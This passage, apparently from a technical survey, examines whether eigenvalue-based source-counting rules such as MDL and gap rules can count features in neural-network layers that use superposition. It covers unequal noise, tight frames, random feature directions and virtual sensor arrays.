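| N = p/4 | 3 | 1 | 79.2% | 99.98% | 1.0% | 0% |
| N = p/8 | 3.83 | 1 | 11.8% | 80.1% | 0.05% | 0% |

The condition for MDL explains the first row. At N = 4p, the true eigenvalue 3 appears at 3.375, for which r − 1 − ln r is about 1.16. MDL counts it only if ¼ ln N is smaller than that, which requires fewer than about 100 samples. The smallest simulation had 128 samples, and MDL found both signals in about a third of trials. As p and N grow together, ln N keeps growing but the signal's eigenvalue does not, so MDL always returned 1 from p = 128 upwards. This is compatible with the proof that MDL is consistent, which assumes a fixed p.

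The new rule does well in the first and third rows but is less reliable in the others. At N = p, the eigenvalue 3 is well above the threshold of 2, but the rule missed it in 18% of trials at p = 512 and counted a third signal in 5%. An eigenvalue above the threshold therefore does not guarantee a correct count at realistic sizes. Nadakuditi and Edelman conjecture, but do not prove, that the rule is consistent, and these simulations support the conjecture.

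### Sources in similar directions

Two strong sources can produce one weak eigenvalue. Suppose that each source alone would add variance s along its own direction, that the two are uncorrelated, and that the cosine of the angle between their directions is ρ. If v₁ and v₂ are unit vectors along the two directions, the eigenvectors of the signal part are v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂. The corresponding eigenvalues of the full covariance matrix are

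σ² + s(1 + ρ) and σ² + s(1 − ρ)

The total added variance is 2s whatever the overlap, but the overlap moves variance from the difference direction to the shared one. Both sources are detectable only if

s(1 − ρ) > σ²√(p/N)

(Nadakuditi and Edelman's printed condition divides the inner product of the two direction vectors by their length, where their own eigenvalue formula requires the squared length. The versions agree for unit vectors.)

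With p = 1,000 and N = 4,000 again, and s = 2σ², either source alone would have an eigenvalue of 3σ², twice the threshold of 1.5σ². With an overlap of ρ = 0.8, the eigenvalues are 4.6σ² and 1.4σ². The second is below the threshold, so the effective number of signals is 1. Detecting both would take more than 6,250 samples, and halving 1 − ρ to 0.1 would quadruple that to 25,000. An eigenvalue rule can therefore undercount linearly independent directions even when there are far fewer of them than dimensions.

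### Noise that is truly unequal

The calculations so far assume that the true noise eigenvalues are equal. Nadakuditi and Edelman set aside the unequal case, which matters a good deal for real sensors because amplifiers drift by different amounts and, in recordings of brain activity, some sensors sit closer to the skin than others.

*Estimation of the Number of Sources in Unbalanced Arrays* describes simulations of ten sensors and three equally strong sources. In one test, the noise variance at each sensor differed from the average by up to 9%. The true eigenvalues were 20.1, 10.9 and 1.93 for the sources, followed by seven noise eigenvalues between 1.07 and 0.92. MDL found the correct number of sources at moderate sample sizes, but from about 10,000 samples it began to count the largest noise eigenvalue as a fourth source. With differences of up to 45%, the noise eigenvalues ranged from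 1.36 to 0.62, and MDL failed at about 750 samples. Using fewer samples would hide the differences in noise, but it would also hide weak sources.

The paper's remedy is to give each sensor its own noise variance. This adds the same p − 1 parameters to every candidate model, so the differences between their penalties don't change. The model is harder to fit because no formula gives the best values directly. The algorithm first estimates the signal part and a common noise level from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors. It then assigns what is left on the diagonal of the covariance matrix to the individual sensors, subtracts it, and repeats until the estimates settle. In the simulations, the probability of error fell towards zero as N grew, even with unequal noise. When the noise was equal, this version needed about 100 more samples than ordinary MDL for the same accuracy.

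The modified rule cannot distinguish a noisy sensor from a source that reaches only one sensor. The paper's example is a diagonal covariance matrix with entries 11, 10.5, 9.5 and 10, which could come from four unequal noise levels, or from one source at the first sensor plus three slightly different noise levels. Such sources are rare in arrays, but a feature in a neural network may lie along the axis of a single neuron, and the modified rule would then treat it as noise. Rotating the activations can also change the modified rule's count, but not the count from a rule that uses only eigenvalues.

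Correlated noise causes the same trouble even if every sensor has the same noise variance. Suppose 1,000 sensors each have noise of variance 1, and the noise in any two has a correlation of 0.01. One noise eigenvalue is then 10.99 and the other 999 are 0.99. A source reaching all the sensors equally in uncorrelated noise would produce the same covariance matrix, so no method based on that matrix can distinguish the two cases.

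Engineers can remove known noise correlations by whitening, a linear transformation that makes the noise covariance equal to the identity matrix. Whitening requires a separate estimate of the noise, for instance from a recording made while the sources are off. A network layer has no obvious counterpart to this recording, because every input activates some features.

*Estimating the Number of Sources in Magnetoencephalography Using Spiked Population Eigenvalues* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested AIC and MDL on simulated magnetoencephalography recordings, which measure the weak magnetic fields that electric currents in the brain produce outside the head. The simulation had 128 sensors, four sources and 1,000 time steps, and the noise at each sensor was proportional to the strength of the signal there. After the data were whitened with an estimated noise covariance, AIC and MDL returned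 between 120 and 127 sources at every noise level, out of a maximum of 127.

Both rules returned 120 to 127 even when Yao and colleagues added no noise, so unequal noise cannot be the whole explanation. Without noise, the trailing eigenvalues should all be zero, and the computed values would be little more than rounding errors. Because the rules depend only on ratios between eigenvalues, rounding errors of different sizes would affect them in the same way as very unequal noise. This probably explains the noise-free result, although Yao and colleagues attribute the overestimates to failures of independence and normality.

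On real data from 102 sensors in an empty recording room, both rules returned only one or two sources. Yao and colleagues call these underestimates because their own method returned three, or two after filtering out frequencies above 50 Hz. The only source they knew of was a device running at about 60 Hz, so the true number is uncertain.

### Why more data make the MDL count worse

The failure at large N follows from the MDL formula. Let c be the relative spread of the trailing eigenvalues, meaning their standard deviation divided by their mean. When c is small, ln(a/g) is approximately c²/2. For real data, the misfit of the model with no signals is therefore about

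(N/2) · p · c²/2 = Npc²/4

The largest model, k = p − 1, has no misfit and a penalty of about ¼p² ln N. It beats the model with no signals once

Nc² > p ln N

If the noise eigenvalues are truly unequal, c approaches a fixed value as N grows. The left side of the inequality then grows in proportion to N and the right side only as ln N, so the inequality holds once N is large enough. With p = 4,096 and c = 0.1, it holds from about 6.4 million samples.

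MDL starts to overcount before that, because it can pick a model between the two extremes. Suppose the 4,096 true noise variances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean. The largest is about 1.36 times the mean, and MDL begins to count it at about a million samples. The count is several hundred at 6.4 million samples and close to the maximum of 4,095 at around ten million. A layer with no features can therefore get almost any count, depending on the number of samples.

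MDL is still a consistent estimator here, but of the number of true eigenvalues above the smallest one. That number is p − 1 when all the noise levels differ.

The inequality also shows why the spread from sampling does not have this effect. Sampling produces a relative spread of √(p/N), and MDL tolerates a spread of up to about √(p ln N / N), which is larger by a factor of √ln N, so pure noise of equal variance stays within the tolerance. Both shrink as data accumulate, so a fixed difference between noise levels eventually exceeds the tolerance.

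Nadakuditi and Edelman's rule would have this problem at much smaller sample sizes. Unequal noise raises their ratio by about c², while for real-valued data with equal noise, the ratio has a standard deviation of only about 2/N across samples. With 100,000 samples, a 10% spread shifts the ratio by 0.01, or 500 standard deviations. The rule would count spurious signals until the remaining eigenvalues looked like equal noise, at a sample size where MDL still returns 0. Its sensitivity to weak signals relies on an exact prediction of how much the eigenvalues of equal noise spread.

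### Rules that look for a gap

An eigenvalue-gap rule requires a gap between the signal and noise eigenvalues, but the noise eigenvalues can be unequal. Silverstein and Combettes (1990), in *Spectral Theory of Large Dimensional Random Matrices Applied to Signal Detection*, used the mathematics behind the Marchenko–Pastur law to work out when such a gap exists. They simulated 50 sensors and 35 sources in noise of variance 1. For this arrangement, theory predicts a gap whenever p/N is below 1.058, so 48 samples are enough.

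In all ten simulations with N = 50, the 15 noise eigenvalues and 35 signal eigenvalues fell on the correct sides of the predicted gap, which ran from 1.124 to 1.167. The gap would have been hard to find without the prediction. In one run, the eigenvalues on either side of it were 0.96 and 1.18, and the next was 1.82. At N = 100 the gap was obvious, with every noise eigenvalue at or below 1.41 and every signal eigenvalue at or above 2.97. Silverstein and Combettes argue that MDL needs far more samples, but they give no MDL counts for these data. Their theory assumes equal noise, so it predicts the gap's location only in that case.

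Yao and colleagues give a gap rule as an explicit procedure:

1. Whiten the data with an estimate of the noise covariance, and sort the eigenvalues.
2. Choose a step size. Without a better choice, use the smallest eigenvalue.
3. Start at the smallest eigenvalue and compare it with the next one up. If the difference is less than half the step size, move up and repeat.
4. Stop at the first larger difference. Everything above it is signal.

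If the procedure reaches the top without finding a large enough difference, it reports that the model does not apply, whereas MDL always returns a number.

Yao and colleagues then group signal eigenvalues that lie close together and count the groups, rather than the eigenvalues, as sources. In their demonstration with 300 dimensions, 100 true eigenvalues are above the noise but have only four distinct values, and the method returns 4. The method also found the correct four sources at every noise level in the brain simulation. But two equally strong sources in perpendicular directions have equal eigenvalues, so the grouping step would count them as one, while the gap step alone would count both.

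Different gap rules can disagree on the same spectrum. The unbalanced array with noise differences of up to 45% had true eigenvalues of 20.13, 10.93 and 2.00 for the three sources, and 1.36 down to 0.62 for the noise. A ratio rule divides each eigenvalue by the next and cuts at the largest quotient. With unlimited data, the rules give these counts:

| Rule | What decides the count | Count |
|---|---|---|
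| Largest difference | 20.13 − 10.93 = 9.20 | 1 |
| Largest ratio | 10.93 / 2.00 = 5.5 | 2 |
| First large difference from below | 2.00 − 1.36 = 0.64, above the limit of 0.31 | 3 |
| MDL | every noise eigenvalue except the smallest counts as a source | 9 |

Only the search from below gives the right answer. Neighbouring noise eigenvalues differ by an average of only 0.12, so the search continues past them and stops at the weakest source. It tolerates unequal noise as long as there are no large gaps between the noise levels and the weakest source is well above the highest of them. A single sensor much noisier than the others would create such a gap and add a false source to the count.

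The largest-difference rule is unaffected by moderate differences in noise, but it fails when the sources differ in strength, because the biggest drop is then often between two source eigenvalues. The ratio rule reduces this problem and, like MDL, is unaffected by a change of gain. It works with unequal noise if the ratio at the true cut exceeds every ratio within the source eigenvalues and within the noise eigenvalues. When N is close to p, the smallest eigenvalues are nearly zero and their ratios can be very large, so a ratio rule would have to exclude the bottom of the spectrum from the search. In one of Silverstein and Combettes' runs with N = 50, the two smallest eigenvalues were 0.00 and 0.01 after rounding.

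More data does not make a gap rule less accurate the way it does MDL, because the measured gaps converge to their true sizes. But if the true spectrum has no gap at the correct count, more data will not create one. In the airborne radar measurements of the previous section, the tenth and eleventh eigenvalues were nearly equal, so no gap or ratio rule would have returned the correct count of ten.

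## Five features in two dimensions: how superposition breaks the rule

The failures so far came from scarce data or uneven noise. Superposition also breaks the description-length rule, and neither more data nor more even noise can fix it. For example, if five features share a two-dimensional layer, the rule returns 0.

### The toy model

The clearest examples come from a small network that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 to see when superposition occurs. Its input f is a list of q feature values, each of which is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into p numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

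x = Wf and f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of offsets (biases), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error in f̂, with each feature weighted by its importance. The experimenter chooses q and can inspect W, so they can easily check a count based on the activations x.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the p most important features and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis would. The ReLU network does the same if every feature is active on every input. As the features become sparser, it stores more than p of them in overlapping directions.

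With five equally important features, two dimensions and each feature active on 5% of inputs, the feature directions form a regular pentagon. If the directions have length 1 and one feature has the value 1 while the others are 0, the readout before the bias and the ReLU is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values. A slight negative bias removes some of the positive leakage into the neighbours, and the network compensates with vectors slightly longer than 1.

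Elhage and colleagues measure the share of a dimension that a feature gets with

D = ‖w‖⁴ / Σⱼ (w·wⱼ)²

where w is the feature's direction and the sum runs over all features, including the feature itself. D is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself and ½ for each of two features in opposite directions. In larger models, the features clustered at a few values of D, each of which corresponds to a regular shape:

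| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D | Eigenvalues of WWᵀ for unit vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 2.67, 2.67, 2.67 |

Elhage and colleagues suspect that such tidy shapes are partly peculiar to the toy model. The last column is the one that matters for an eigenvalue rule, because it shows that all the eigenvalues within each shape are equal.

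### Why the eigenvalues come out equal

If the features are independent and all have variance v, their covariance matrix S is vI. The covariance matrix of the activations, WSWᵀ + σ²I, then becomes

vWWᵀ + σ²I

The matrix WWᵀ is called the frame operator, a term from frame theory, the study of sets of vectors that span a space and may outnumber its dimensions. Each eigenvalue of the activations' covariance matrix is v times an eigenvalue of the frame operator, plus σ², where v is the variance of a feature. In the toy model, v is about 0.016 for a feature that is active on 5% of inputs.

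A tight frame is a set of vectors whose frame operator is a multiple of the identity matrix. Equivalently, all the eigenvalues of the frame operator are equal (*A brief introduction to Hilbert space frame theory and its applications*, 2015). All the shapes in the table are tight frames.

There is a reason to expect tight frames from training. For unit vectors, the eigenvalues λ of the frame operator always add up to q, however the vectors are arranged. The sum of their squares equals the total squared overlap:

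λ₁² + … + λₚ² = Σᵢⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

For a fixed sum of eigenvalues, the left side is smallest when they all equal q/p. An arrangement that minimizes squared interference therefore makes the spectrum flat, and the description-length rule counts a flat spectrum as pure noise. The toy model does not minimize exactly this quantity, because negative overlaps add little to its loss after the ReLU, but its solutions come close.

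Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove that a ReLU readout can identify the active features with high probability if the feature directions form a nearly tight frame with little overlap between any two, and the expected number of active features is at most of order p/log q. They assume that each feature is either on or off, which is simpler than in the toy model.

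### The pentagon

The five directions of the pentagon are (cos θ, sin θ) for θ = 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. The squared cosines sum to 2.5, as do the squared sines, and the products of sine and cosine sum to zero. The frame operator is therefore 2.5 times the identity, and both eigenvalues of the activations are 2.5v + σ².

With p = 2, the rule can only return 0 or 1. The model with k = 0 fits the true spectrum perfectly and has no penalty, while the model with k = 1 has a penalty of ln N. The rule's estimate therefore converges to 0 as N grows.

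The count settles slowly because the features are sparse. With N inputs, Gaussian data would give a false count of 1 with probability 1/N. The sample variance of a feature that is active on 5% of inputs fluctuates much more than that of a Gaussian feature, so the squared difference between the two sample eigenvalues is about four times as large on average. This raises the probability of a false count to roughly N^(−0.24), which is 11% at 10,000 inputs and 3.5% at a million.

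A wider layer changes the answer. If the same pentagon lies in a plane inside a ten-dimensional layer, with v = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the eigenvalues are 2.6 twice and 0.1 eight times. At N = 100, these exact eigenvalues give MDL scores of 570 for k = 0, 458 for k = 1, 44 for k = 2 and 62 for k = 3. The rule therefore returns 2, the dimension of the plane.

Two perpendicular features of variance 2.5 in the wider layer would produce the same covariance matrix as the five features, and the rule would correctly count 2. In the two-dimensional layer, the rule would return 0 for them, as it does for the pentagon. The rule can therefore fail without superposition, because when features of equal strength fill every dimension, no noise-only direction is left for comparison. With superposition, the rule also fails in the wider layer, where it still returns 2 for the five features.

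### Two games in three dimensions

In a slightly larger example, the rule returns a number that is neither the dimension nor the number of features. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical layer with five features: rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails. The first three form a triangle in a plane, and the last two point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to it. Elhage and colleagues' toy model also produces this arrangement, a triangular bipyramid in which the triangle's features each have D = 2/3 and the opposite pair each have D = 1/2.

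The triangle contributes two frame eigenvalues of 1.5, because three features share two dimensions, and the pair contributes one of 2. With v = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the activations have eigenvalues 2.1, 1.6 and 1.6. The scores are:

| k | Misfit | Penalty | MDL at N = 500 | MDL at N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0127 N | 0 | 6.3 | 25.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 ln N | 9.3 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 ln N | 15.5 | 19.0 |

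The first two scores are equal at about 790 samples. (The formula for complex data would put the change at about 637.) The rule returns 0 below that number and 1 above it, though chance differences between samples blur the boundary. When it returns 1, it counts the coin axis, which holds two features, and treats the plane of rock, paper and scissors as noise. No sample size gives 5, because the largest candidate is 2.

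The calculation assumes that the five features vary independently, but in real games the moves exclude one another. If every input contains exactly one hand move and one side of the coin, and each active feature has the value 1, the variances become 1.1, 0.6 and 0.6 with the same noise. The rule's count then rises from 0 to 1 at about 109 samples, but it still never goes higher.

Ivanov and colleagues prove that the toy model tends towards spectra made of such flat steps. The D values of all features sum to at most the rank of W. If the sum equals this rank, each feature direction lies within one eigenspace (the set of directions that share an eigenvalue), and the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame. In the games example, the sum is 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, which is the maximum.

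The proof compares each feature's D with its leverage, wᵀF⁺w, where F is the frame operator and F⁺ is its inverse on the space that the features span. The leverages add up to the rank. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, D is at most the leverage, and the two are equal only if w is an eigenvector of F. So if the values of D also add up to the rank, each must equal the corresponding leverage, and every feature direction is an eigenvector of F.

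To test the assumption, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features each, widths from 16 to 512 and a wide range of sparsities. The total of D was close to the width, differing slightly for the sparsest features. They have checked this only in toy models. Where the assumption holds and the noise is equal in all directions, the description-length rule treats the lowest step of the spectrum as noise and, given enough data, counts the dimensions of the higher steps.

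The number of features can be calculated from the frame operator if their lengths are known. For unit vectors, it is the sum of the eigenvalues, here 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5. The activations alone aren't enough to determine the number, because their total variance is 5v + 3σ² and v isn't known in advance. Ten features, each with half the variance and two along each original direction, would give the same covariance matrix.

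### From partial to full representation

The toy model may also drop some features entirely, so it is unclear which q an ideal count should return. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained models with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on an average input. Although all the features had the same frequency and importance, in narrow layers they split into two groups, one with vectors of similar length and one with vectors close to zero. As the layer became wider, the first group grew until it included every feature.

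Guo and colleagues explain this transition by comparing the loss from dropping a feature, which is roughly its variance whatever the width p, with the loss from representing it, which comes from interference and falls in proportion to 1/p. For their data, their approximate formulas give equal losses per feature at a width of about 130. Representing every feature takes about twice that width, because each added feature also interferes with all the others. In general, the critical width is proportional to E ln(q/E), where q is the number of features and E is the average number active. For 10,000 features and E = 50, the formula gives about 265, or 38 features per dimension, but it applies strictly only when q/E is extremely large.

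To count the represented features, they applied the participation ratio to the squared lengths of the feature vectors rather than the eigenvalues. This count always exceeded the width, so there was superposition on both sides of the transition. Computing the count requires knowing W.

An eigenvalue count would probably miss the transition. Guo and colleagues' theory assumes that the represented features are close to a tight frame. If they formed one exactly, every eigenvalue of the activations would equal v times the squared length of the vectors times the number of represented features per dimension, plus σ². Crossing the critical width would change this common value, but the rule would return 0 on both sides.

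In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated some of the toy experiments. With 32 features in eight dimensions and importance falling by 10% from one feature to the next, the model represented the 22 most important features and dropped the rest. With 160 equally important features in 20 dimensions, each active on 1% of inputs, the model represented all of them. Bal calls this second result a distinct regime of "diffuse sharing", because the squared lengths averaged 1.40 but D was about 0.08.

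However, the printed formula for D omits a factor of the squared length that Elhage and colleagues include. With that factor, D is about 0.11, close to the tight-frame value of 20/160 = 0.125. So the regime is probably an ordinary, nearly tight frame with eight features per dimension.

### Ten random directions per dimension

Feature directions that are random instead of optimized don't give a flat spectrum. Suppose that q = 10p and that the directions are independent random unit vectors. The average squared overlap between two of them is 1/p, only slightly more than the 0.9/p of a tight frame. But the frame operator now has the same form as the sample covariance matrix of pure noise, with features in the role of samples. In a wide layer without noise, its eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, so those of the activations range from

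v(√(q/p) − 1)² = 4.7v to v(√(q/p) + 1)² = 17.3v

Noise of variance 10v, measured with ten samples per dimension, would produce the same range of eigenvalues. The 2026 study *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* uses the Marchenko–Pastur bulk as a reference for noise-like activations, but here the bulk consists entirely of features.

The two cases respond differently to more data. The relative spread of the eigenvalues is √(p/N) for pure noise but √(p/q + p/N) for the random features. With p = 1,000, q = 10,000 and N = 1,000,000 inputs, the spread is 0.03 for pure noise and 0.32 for the features. Adding inputs can never bring the second figure below 0.316, because p/q does not depend on N.

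The description-length rule responds to this permanent spread as it does to unequal noise. In this example it returns 0 up to just under 50,000 inputs. With more inputs, it starts counting the largest eigenvalues, and the count eventually approaches 999. Nothing in the rule makes the count settle at 10,000 or any other number related to the features.

If the directions were known to be random, the features equally strong and the noise negligible, one could estimate the number of features from the spread, by dividing p by the squared relative spread after subtracting the part due to sampling. This formula fails for a tight frame such as the pentagon, which has no spread, so the formula would give infinitely many features instead of five.

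Overlaps measured in real models are not enough to tell which case applies. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined the output matrices of four families of open language models, which have one vector per vocabulary token. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/p. Both random directions and tight frames with many vectors per dimension would produce this result, although their spectra are very different.

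### Common and rare features

Features in real data differ greatly in frequency. The signal part of the covariance matrix is then a weighted sum,

v₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + v_q w_q w_qᵀ

where vᵢ is the variance of feature i. If a feature is rare and its typical strength when active stays the same, its variance is nearly proportional to its frequency. Common features therefore contribute more.

A small difference can change the count. If one feature of the pentagon had twice the variance of the others and the directions stayed fixed, the noise-free eigenvalues would be 3.5v and 2.5v. The rule's count would change from 0 to 1 at about 430 inputs.

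With many random directions, a common feature has to be considerably stronger than the rest to stand out. Let all the other features have variance v. Random matrix theory then gives a simple condition for a feature of variance v₁ to produce an eigenvalue outside the bulk, even with unlimited data:

v₁ > v(1 + √(q/p))

With ten features per dimension, v₁ must be more than 4.2 times v for the feature's eigenvalue to separate from the bulk. A feature of variance 10v gives an eigenvalue of 21.1v, above the bulk's upper edge at 17.3v. A feature of variance 3v stays hidden in the bulk, even with more inputs. The threshold rises with the number of features, so an eigenvalue plot reveals fewer features in a layer that uses superposition more heavily.

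Frequencies may also fall gradually, without a clear division into common and rare. Word frequencies are roughly proportional to 1/rank. If the variances are too, features k and k + 1 differ in variance by about 1/k² of the largest variance. Random directions overlap by about 1/√p, which mixes the two features by about 1/(k√p). This mixing is small compared with the difference in variance only if k is well below √p, which is 64 for a layer of width 4,096. On this rough estimate, at most a few dozen eigenvectors correspond to single features. After that, each eigenvector combines several features, and the spectrum declines smoothly, with no gap to mark the change.

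Training also adapts the feature directions to how often each feature occurs. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of the pentagon more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, until below a certain frequency the network stopped representing the rare feature and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. If the pairs are perpendicular, the frame operator is twice the identity, so the count for the remaining four features is again 0.

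Guo and colleagues found a similar order of priority in large toy models. Networks represented the more frequent features first, and uneven frequencies increased the width needed for full representation. Among represented features, the frequent ones took up more of the available dimensions. Their vectors were slightly shorter, whereas Liu, Liu and Gore found longer vectors for frequent features. This disagreement may come from the training methods, since the 2025 experiments included an extra term that pulled vector lengths towards 1 or towards 0.

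An eigenvalue count can therefore miss a rare feature for two reasons. The network may not represent the feature, in which case the count correctly excludes it. Or the network may represent it well enough for a ReLU readout to recover, but with too little variance to stand out from the bulk of the spectrum. We can't tell which has happened from the spectrum alone.

### Why no rule based on covariance can count the features

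A better penalty or a better noise model would not solve the problem. Let C be the signal part of any covariance matrix, with rank r. For every whole number q from r upwards, there are q uncorrelated features that produce exactly C. The construction has three steps:

1. Multiply each of the r eigenvectors of C that have positive eigenvalues by the square root of its eigenvalue, and put the results side by side as the columns of a p × r matrix B. Then BBᵀ = C, so B is a kind of square root of C.
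2. Choose any r × q matrix Q whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Such a matrix exists whenever q ≥ r, and it satisfies QQᵀ = I.
3. Take the q columns of W = BQ as feature directions, and give each feature variance 1.

The signal covariance is then

WWᵀ = BQQᵀBᵀ = BBᵀ = C

Producing C takes at least r features, because the rank of WWᵀ is at most the number of columns of W. So a covariance matrix sets a lower limit on the number of features but no upper limit. The signal covariance of the two games could equally come from three features, six or a million. The rank can never exceed the width of the layer, which is why Bereska and colleagues reject eigenvalues as a way of detecting more features than neurons.

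Requiring all features to be equally strong doesn't exclude the alternatives either. By the Schur–Horn theorem, as Cahill and Fickus (2011) state it in *Constructing finite frames of a given spectrum and set of lengths*, vectors with given lengths and a given frame spectrum exist exactly when the spectrum majorizes the squared lengths. This means that the two lists have the same total, and that for every j the j largest eigenvalues add up to at least as much as the j largest squared lengths. Equal lengths always meet this condition, because no list with the same total is more even. *The fundamentals of Spectral Tetris frame constructions* (2014) states the consequence that a frame of equal-length vectors exists for any invertible frame operator and any number of vectors at least equal to the dimension.

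Assuming that the features are sparse does not narrow the choice for a method that uses only covariances. The construction requires only that the features be uncorrelated and have variance 1, so it still works if they are independent, never negative and active on one input in a thousand. If the features and the noise are Gaussian and the means are equal, the alternatives produce activations with the same distribution, because the mean and covariance matrix determine a Gaussian distribution. No method can then distinguish them. Sparse features are not Gaussian, so methods that use higher-order statistics may be able to distinguish the alternatives.

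The same limit affects measures of how similar two networks are. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) analyses several standard measures that depend on covariances or inner products between activations. When two networks encode the same q uncorrelated features along independent random directions in p dimensions, two of the measures give a similarity of about p/(p + q), or only 0.09 with ten features per dimension. In some of the paper's simulations, two networks that shared only part of their features scored higher than two that shared all of them, because the second pair had compressed the features more.

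### What the rule still measures

In white noise, the rule still estimates the dimension of the space that the feature directions span, as long as they do not span the whole activation space. The features can be sparse, because the conditions for a consistent count in *Robust Multiple Signal Classification via Probability Measure Transformation* do not require Gaussian data.

That dimension equals the number of features when their directions are linearly independent, even if they overlap a good deal. Take five unit vectors in a ten-dimensional layer, each at 60° to every other. The frame operator has eigenvalues 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, followed by five zeros. With v = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the exact spectrum of the activations is 3.1, then 0.6 four times and 0.1 five times, and MDL gives the correct count of 5 from about 30 samples. These features interfere with one another more than neighbours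 in the pentagon, which are 72° apart. The rule still succeeds because none of the five directions is a linear combination of the others, whereas in the pentagon any two neighbouring directions can be combined to give the other three.

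## Nine sources and six sensors: counting beyond the number of sensors

Array engineers also have to deal with more sources than sensors. An aircraft receiving a wide band of frequencies over a city can easily pick up more transmitters than it has antennas. Engineers cannot count the transmitters from the covariance matrix alone, so they also use either the known positions of the sensors or statistics of higher order than the covariance.

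### A virtual array from six sensors

Liu and Buck (2019) simulated nine sources and six sensors in *Wideband Source Enumeration Using Sparse Array Periodogram Averaging in Low Snapshot Scenarios*. The sensors stand on a line at positions 1, 2, 5, 6, 12 and 14, measured in half wavelengths. Every whole-number separation from 1 to 13 occurs between some pair of sensors. Engineers call this a minimum-redundancy array, because few separations occur twice (here only 1 and 4).

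The separations matter because a distant source reaches the array as a plane wave, whose phase changes by the same amount with every half wavelength along the line. If the sources are uncorrelated, the covariance between two sensors depends only on their separation d:

r(d) = s₁e^(−iπdu₁) + … + s_q e^(−iπdu_q), plus σ² when d = 0

Here s₁ to s_q are the powers of the sources, and u₁ to u_q are the cosines of the angles between their directions and the line of sensors. The six sensors measure every correlation that 14 evenly spaced sensors would. Putting r(a − b) in row a and column b of a 14 × 14 matrix gives the covariance matrix of this virtual array. With nine sources, nine of its eigenvalues exceed σ² and the other five equal σ².

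This does not contradict the proof that a covariance matrix sets no upper limit on the number of features. That proof allowed any feature directions, whereas here the sensor positions determine everything about a source's direction vector except one angle. Nine angles, nine powers and the noise variance make 19 unknowns, and the correlations at separations 0 to 13 provide 27 real numbers. If the positions were unknown, each direction would have ten free parameters, making 100 unknowns in total, and the covariance matrix of six sensors contains only 36 real numbers.

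### Why MDL misses the nine sources

Each simulated source was as strong as the noise at each sensor. The signals covered a 40 Hz band, which Liu and Buck split into 41 narrower bands. They computed how much power seemed to arrive from each direction in each band, then averaged the results across bands. Averaging weakens spurious peaks because they move as the frequency changes, while real sources stay in the same direction. A Fourier transform of the average gives the correlations for the virtual array.

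Ordinary MDL had no minimum at nine with either three or ten samples per band. Liu and Buck compared four ways of building the matrix in a companion paper, *Broadband Sparse Array Focusing Via Spatial Periodogram Averaging and Correlation Resampling* (2019), and MDL had no minimum at nine with any of them. These are single runs, but there is a good reason for the failure. MDL's formula applies to the sample covariance matrix of p sensors that all took readings together, and there were no such readings from 14 sensors.

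In a real 14-sensor array, the sampling error in the noise eigenvalues is proportional to σ². In the virtual array, the error in each correlation is proportional to the total power at a sensor, which is 10σ² with nine sources. Three samples in each of 41 bands carry about as much information as 123 samples in one band, so the error is about 10σ²/√123, or 0.9σ², for a separation that occurs only once. The noise eigenvalues then spread much further than MDL allows for, and some can become negative, so Liu and Buck use their absolute values. With two sources, the total power is 3σ² and the error is 0.27σ², and MDL gave the right number in an example run as long as the sources were well separated.

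Liu and Buck's alternative, the MDL-gap rule, looks at how much the MDL score changes with each added source:

MDL-gap(k) = [MDL(k) − MDL(k − 1)] / N, for k = 1, …, 13

The estimate is the k with the lowest value, where a single step shortens the description most. Ordinary MDL instead keeps adding sources as long as the description gets any shorter.

An example shows the difference. The 14 true eigenvalues add up to 14 × 10σ² = 140σ², and the five noise eigenvalues account for 5σ² of this, so the nine signal eigenvalues average 15σ². Suppose that σ² is 1, that all nine measure exactly 15, and that sampling error turns the five noise eigenvalues into 2.0, 1.4, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. With N = 123, the scores are:

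| k | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDL | 1,110 | 581 | 546 | 514 | 487 | 469 |
| MDL-gap | −1.08 | −4.30 | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.22 | −0.14 |

MDL returns 13, the largest count it can. MDL-gap returns 9, because the ninth source shortens the description far more than any other.

Liu and Buck prove that, with unlimited data, their rule never counts too many sources, and that it is exactly right if the signal eigenvalues are equal. Equal source powers don't guarantee this, because sources in overlapping directions have unequal eigenvalues. If some sources are much stronger than others, the steepest step can come too early. How much variation the rule tolerates is an open problem. The rule also has no candidate k = 0, so it reports at least one source even in pure noise.

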